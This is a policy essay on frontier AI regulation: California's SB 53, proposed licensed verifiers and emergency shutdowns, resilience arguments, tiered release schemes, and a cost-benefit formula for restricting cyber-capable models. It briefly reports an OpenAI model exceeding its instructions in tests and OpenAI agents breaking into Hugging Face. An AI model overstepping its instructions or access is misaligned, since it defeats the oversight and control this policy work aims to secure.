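California passed its main law on frontier models, SB 53, in 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required rigorous safety testing, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to publish those precautions and report serious incidents.

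The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the law will produce evidence about risks before the state commits to rules that might not work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois also relies on independent audits. But if a company writes its own safety plan, an auditor can confirm that the company followed the plan even if the plan is too weak.

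In November 2026 a panel that Newsom had appointed after the Hugging Face attack proposed a way to fix this. The state would set minimum standards for safety and security. State-licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess models throughout training and use, and give regulators their full findings. California could revoke a verifier's licence if it lacked skill or independence. The panel also suggested that officials, not the AI companies, might choose which verifier examines each model, which would remove most of the soft pressure that Saurous described.

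The state could also order a company to halt a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once it had passed. Anthropic had no comparable protections in June, when a letter from the Commerce Department led it to turn off two models.

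Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut down their models. The state could also limit how far developers use AI to design new AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

This plan would give California much of what an approval agency offers, including outside testing and a way to stop a dangerous model, without requiring official approval before every release. A safe model would therefore reach users sooner than under a licensing system. The drawback is that the state would still bear the burden of proof in an emergency. If the evidence is only worrying, the model stays available while officials look for stronger evidence. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the panel also admits a halt would be hard to enforce against copies running on independent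 servers, so the plan does little about published weights.

None of it is law yet. The legislature returned on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verifier, so the first verifiers are still some way off.

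### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that controlling access to models is the right aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model writing a marketing email lacks the information to determine whether the text will be used for fraud. The email provider can see who sent it, how many copies went out and where the links lead, so it is much better placed to stop the fraud. They also think restrictions will fail as more groups become able to build powerful models. Until then, they argue, a few companies hold most of the power and everyone depends on the same few systems, so a flaw in one affects everybody at once. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt.

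Resilience works against foreign models and published weights, which is an important advantage over licensing. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence no matter who asks for it or which model helped them. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to collect information about AI, for example through incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Events in 2026 support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case and weaken another part. Under Project Glasswing, the model found software flaws faster than maintainers could repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that governments should pay for more maintainers instead of arguing over who gets the model. But the backlog also shows that defences improve slowly even when defenders know exactly what to repair.

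Resilience to a new pathogen is even harder to achieve, because the pathogen may spread through several countries before anyone identifies it. Screening DNA orders helps only if nearly every supplier does it.

Anderljung and colleagues recommend such screening alongside their licences, and a government could do both. The two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime. Supporters of licensing want to hold back the most dangerous abilities while hospitals, software maintainers and DNA companies prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor think the restrictions would themselves do lasting damage, and they could be right if a government finds it easier to delay a model than to pay for better defences.

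## Which release regime suits which level of capability?

Whether to restrict models or build resilience could depend on what a model can do. Several researchers have proposed letting anyone download weak models but allowing only some people to use dangerous ones.

### Three proposals

Toh and Jain propose three tiers, one each for learning, exploration (research and development) and full-scale frontier AI. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to publish weights only as far as the evidence of safety allows. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that restriction can only be temporary, so how people use the extra time matters most.

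| Proposal | What the deciders look at | Who decides | What changes access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, field of use, and stated purpose with evidence of safety | An independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute | A higher rating on any of the four, or missing evidence of safety |
| Özcan and colleagues | What the model can do in specific threat scenarios | AI safety institutes set thresholds, and developers apply them | Crossing a threshold, or better protection for published weights |
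| Toner | When a dangerous ability first appears and when it will be widely available | No single body | Time, because the ability gets cheaper to reproduce |

Under Toh and Jain's scheme, a system goes into the highest tier that any of its four ratings indicates. Suppose a company offers a mathematics tutor to schools. Its purpose suggests Tier 1 and its general ability suggests Tier 2. But if the tutor can also work in other software for long periods without human approval, its autonomy puts it in Tier 3. Only vetted organisations could use it, through a service that records what they do. A company therefore can't get a powerful system into a lower tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain also want a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build a system.

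The evaluation body would consider training compute and general benchmarks, but tests for dangerous abilities would count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. The body could also place a system one tier higher until the developer supplied evidence that the safeguards work. Toh and Jain do a much better job of explaining how a system moves up a tier than how it moves down. A model doesn't lose ability as it ages, so it would leave Tier 3 only if the body moved the boundary.

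Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, propose steps between closed and open release. Most models would stay free to download. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers with verified credentials could still apply to download it, much as they apply for health data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights. If none of these steps were safe enough, the developer would not release the model, even if that left most of the world without it.

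Downloads for verified researchers are the weakest step, because any researcher's copy could leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Özcan and colleagues would allow wider access if developers found reliable ways to trace copies or make weights tamper-resistant, but they acknowledge these methods are at an early stage.

Toner argues that training a model at the frontier keeps getting more expensive, but matching a level someone has already reached quickly gets cheaper. She estimates that an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A model that could help a novice make smallpox would still be dangerous after it had fallen behind the frontier. To keep that ability from terrorists forever, governments would have to monitor more and smaller computers every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs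 less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

She therefore calls the head start an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to build defences. They can lengthen it by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Forecasting lets them start preparing without making anyone wait for a model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, because restriction becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced models and because it blocks useful work along with harmful work.

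Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control, or that it would work if several new threats arrived at once.

### Why one scale of capability isn't enough

A model can be ordinary in biology and dangerous in cybersecurity, so a single score can put it in the wrong tier. In an example from Özcan and colleagues, Anthropic judged in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and protected it accordingly. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on a general index of ability. They see this as a sign of inconsistent standards, which it may be, but they also note that the index and Anthropic's tests measured different things. R1 could therefore have been more capable overall but less able to help people make weapons.

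Even "biology" can be too broad a category. The US National Academies studied specialised tools, such as protein-design programs, and concluded that these could not create a pandemic virus on their own. The research organisation RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought making a biological weapon still took considerable human expertise, but a regulator who read only one of the reports might monitor the wrong kind of model.

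Toh and Jain's rule bases a model's tier on the field where it is most dangerous. That is safe, but if a model is dangerous only in cybersecurity, teachers and chemists lose access too. A company that hosts its model can be more selective. Anthropic and OpenAI let the public use their best models for most work and reserve advanced cyber functions for vetted users. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do this, because everyone gets the whole model. Unless it can remove the dangerous ability before publication, it has to base the decision to publish on the field where the model is most dangerous.

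The same level of ability can also help defenders more in one field than in another. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's owner can repair it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that a restricted OpenAI model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, and that a search of the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems, produced patches for 948 possible problems at a cost of $1.2 million. A model equally good at designing viruses doesn't give doctors an equivalent repair. Toner's suggestions for biology include vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, but most of these would take years.

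Software fixes only help once people install them. Epoch AI gave Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since its release. According to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model identified which changes fixed security flaws and exploited those flaws in the older version. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. The same method failed against Chrome, even after Epoch spent about $100,000.

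A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is before most people have installed the fix. Defenders may gain very little from a head start if they use it to write fixes but don't get them installed.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new model and must choose between restricted access and access for everyone. The comparison depends on five quantities:

- L is the length of the head start in months.
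- H is the harm that restriction avoids each month.
- B is the benefit that people lose each month because they can't use the model.
- P is the later harm that defenders prevent by using the head start to prepare.
- C is the cost of running the restriction, including vetting, monitoring and security.

Restriction pays when L(H − B) + P is greater than C.

All the numbers here are invented. H is $2 billion a month, B is $1.5 billion a month and C is $3 billion in total. If defenders can repair the danger, four months of preparation saves $6 billion later, but half a month saves only $0.5 billion because defenders have little time to test and install anything. If they can't repair it, preparation saves nothing, so P is zero.

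| Danger | L | L(H − B) | P | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | 4 months | $2 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | Gain of $5 billion |
| Repairable | 0.5 months | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | Loss of $2.25 billion |
| Not repairable | 4 months | $2 billion | 0 | $3 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| Not repairable | 0.5 months | $0.25 billion | 0 | $3 billion | Loss of $2.75 billion |

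Restriction does worse against a danger nobody can repair because H is the same in every row, and without repairs the restriction only postpones the harm. But dangers that are hard to repair, such as a new pathogen, may also be much worse. If there were a 1% chance each month of a disaster costing $500 billion, H would be $5 billion. Four months of restriction would then produce a gain of $11 billion even with no preparation, while half a month would still produce a loss of $1.25 billion.

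More generally, when P is zero, restriction is worthwhile only if H is greater than B + C/L. In this example, H has to exceed $2.25 billion a month if the head start is four months, and $7.5 billion a month if it is half a month. A very short restriction is therefore hard to justify unless it is cheap or the danger is extreme.

### Applying it to three kinds of model

If a model is **well behind the frontier**, people can usually already download something at least as capable. In that case, restricting the model prevents no harm and gives no extra time to prepare, but still costs money. The developer can make the model generally available or publish its weights. Specialised models are the exception. A small model trained on virus data might be the best in its field but poor at everything else, so the developer has to compare the model with its rivals in each dangerous field.

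If a model is **level with the best open model**, an attacker who can't get it will use the open one instead. H is small, and so is B, because honest users have an alternative too. Suppose H is $0.3 billion a month, B is $0.5 billion, L is half a month and P is $0.1 billion. The left side of the formula comes to zero, so a $3 billion programme would be a waste and general availability makes sense. Before publishing the weights, the developer should also check the model against a fixed limit on dangerous ability.

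A developer about to publish something better than any existing open model could still give defenders a short warning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments before publishing its weights. An arrangement like this costs far less than a permanent vetting programme. With the invented figures for a repairable danger, half a month of restriction would be worthwhile if it cost less than $0.75 billion.

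If a model is **at the frontier in a dangerous field**, restriction is most likely to be worthwhile, and the developer should keep the weights private. It can restrict use in that field and let the public use the model for other work if the safeguards are strong enough. This keeps B low, because most users get most of what they want. If the safeguards fail easily, the developer has to restrict the whole model.

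Four months is a realistic head start for closed models in some cyber abilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But the head start varies by skill. GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of cyber ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The AI Security Institute's range is four to seven months. The lower figure came from short tasks and the higher one from long simulated attacks, though The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the higher figure rests on fewer tests.

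The formula works for misuse, but it doesn't work well for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its instructions in OpenAI's tests, because the model could also exceed a vetted user's instructions.

### Which numbers would people dispute?

Supporters of restriction think H is large and will grow. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect restrictions on some abilities to become more necessary as AI improves. Anthropic warned in April that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe if abilities like those of Mythos Preview spread.

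In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) defends a much lower estimate. Earlier in the autumn, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden collapse, and noted that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Researchers then disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, in what became known as "Black October". Lambert largely kept his view but admitted that he was nervous about it.

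The evidence from October doesn't settle the matter. A rise in disclosed flaws shows that people are finding more of them, and many of those people are defenders. Lambert is right that an attacker needs more than a flaw. In Epoch's Firefox experiment, for example, the attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page. On the other hand, criminals may take longer than a couple of months to build a new tool into their work, so little sign of harm early on is only weak evidence that H is small.

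B is also in dispute, because open models help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If Delangue is right, restricting a model reduces security as well as convenience, and B is higher than it looks.

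The resilience camp puts most weight on C. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort at least had a physical material to control, enriched uranium. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Both the effort of enforcement and the concentration of power belong in C, although they are hard to express in dollars.

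Restriction could also reduce P if it diverts money and attention from repairs, as the Stimson Center fears. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) supports restricted access but shares part of this concern. It compares restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which only helps if people use the time well. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than Western ones and too few elderly people took them. As a result, many people died when the restrictions ended.

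To get a high P, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, using digital copies of hospitals for testing. Giving hospitals the model itself would achieve less. "A hospital isn’t going to know what to do with it," said Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 76*.

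In the worked example, the four-month restriction on a repairable danger gains $5 billion. These changes show how much depends on each disputed number.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| H is $1 billion a month instead of $2 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
| P is $3 billion instead of $6 billion | Gain of $2 billion |
| C is $6 billion instead of $3 billion | Gain of $2 billion |
| Any two of these changes together | Loss of $1 billion or $2 billion |

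So someone could accept Lambert's doubts about H and still favour restriction, as long as defenders used the time well and the programme stayed cheap. If defenders can't fix a danger, the argument is almost entirely about H and L. Supporters and critics could settle some of this by publishing how many fixes people installed during a restriction, how many honest applicants lost access and what the vetting cost.

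### When should restriction end?

Once a restriction is running, the developer has already paid to set it up and only has to decide whether another month would do more good than harm. The formula treats H as constant, but successful repairs reduce it. Suppose that after two months H has fallen to $0.8 billion a month, and one more month of preparation would save $0.4 billion later. The extra month would be worth $1.2 billion but would cost users $1.5 billion, so the restriction should end even though no open model has caught up.

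Restriction should also end once an open model has the capability that justified it, because attackers then have that capability anyway and the restriction mostly hinders defenders. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench weakens the case for still withholding Mythos Preview over its ability to write exploits, but it is little evidence of whether GLM-5.3 can carry out a long attack as well. The developer should give the open model the same tests that led to the restriction, because models with similar general scores could still differ greatly in the capability that caused concern. Restricting newer, more capable models needs its own justification.

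Better safeguards can allow a developer to end restricted access sooner. If it can show that its safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests without blocking much legitimate work, it can offer the model to everyone without publishing the weights, and keep most of the protection.

The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide when a restriction ends. It may want to prolong a restriction that gives its favoured customers an advantage, or end one early because a competitor has released something similar. For repairable dangers, one solution is to set an end date at the start and extend it only if the developer can persuade an independent body that another month is worthwhile. Toh and Jain's evaluation body could judge these requests, and this arrangement would give their scheme the route down from Tier 3 that it lacks.

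An automatic end date makes less sense for a danger that defenders can't repair, because time alone doesn't reduce the harm. The developer should keep the weights private until it has evidence that the danger is smaller than it feared, that new defences work, or that the same ability is already available elsewhere. If the ability has already spread, the restriction achieves little, and the money would do more good spent on detecting and surviving an attack.
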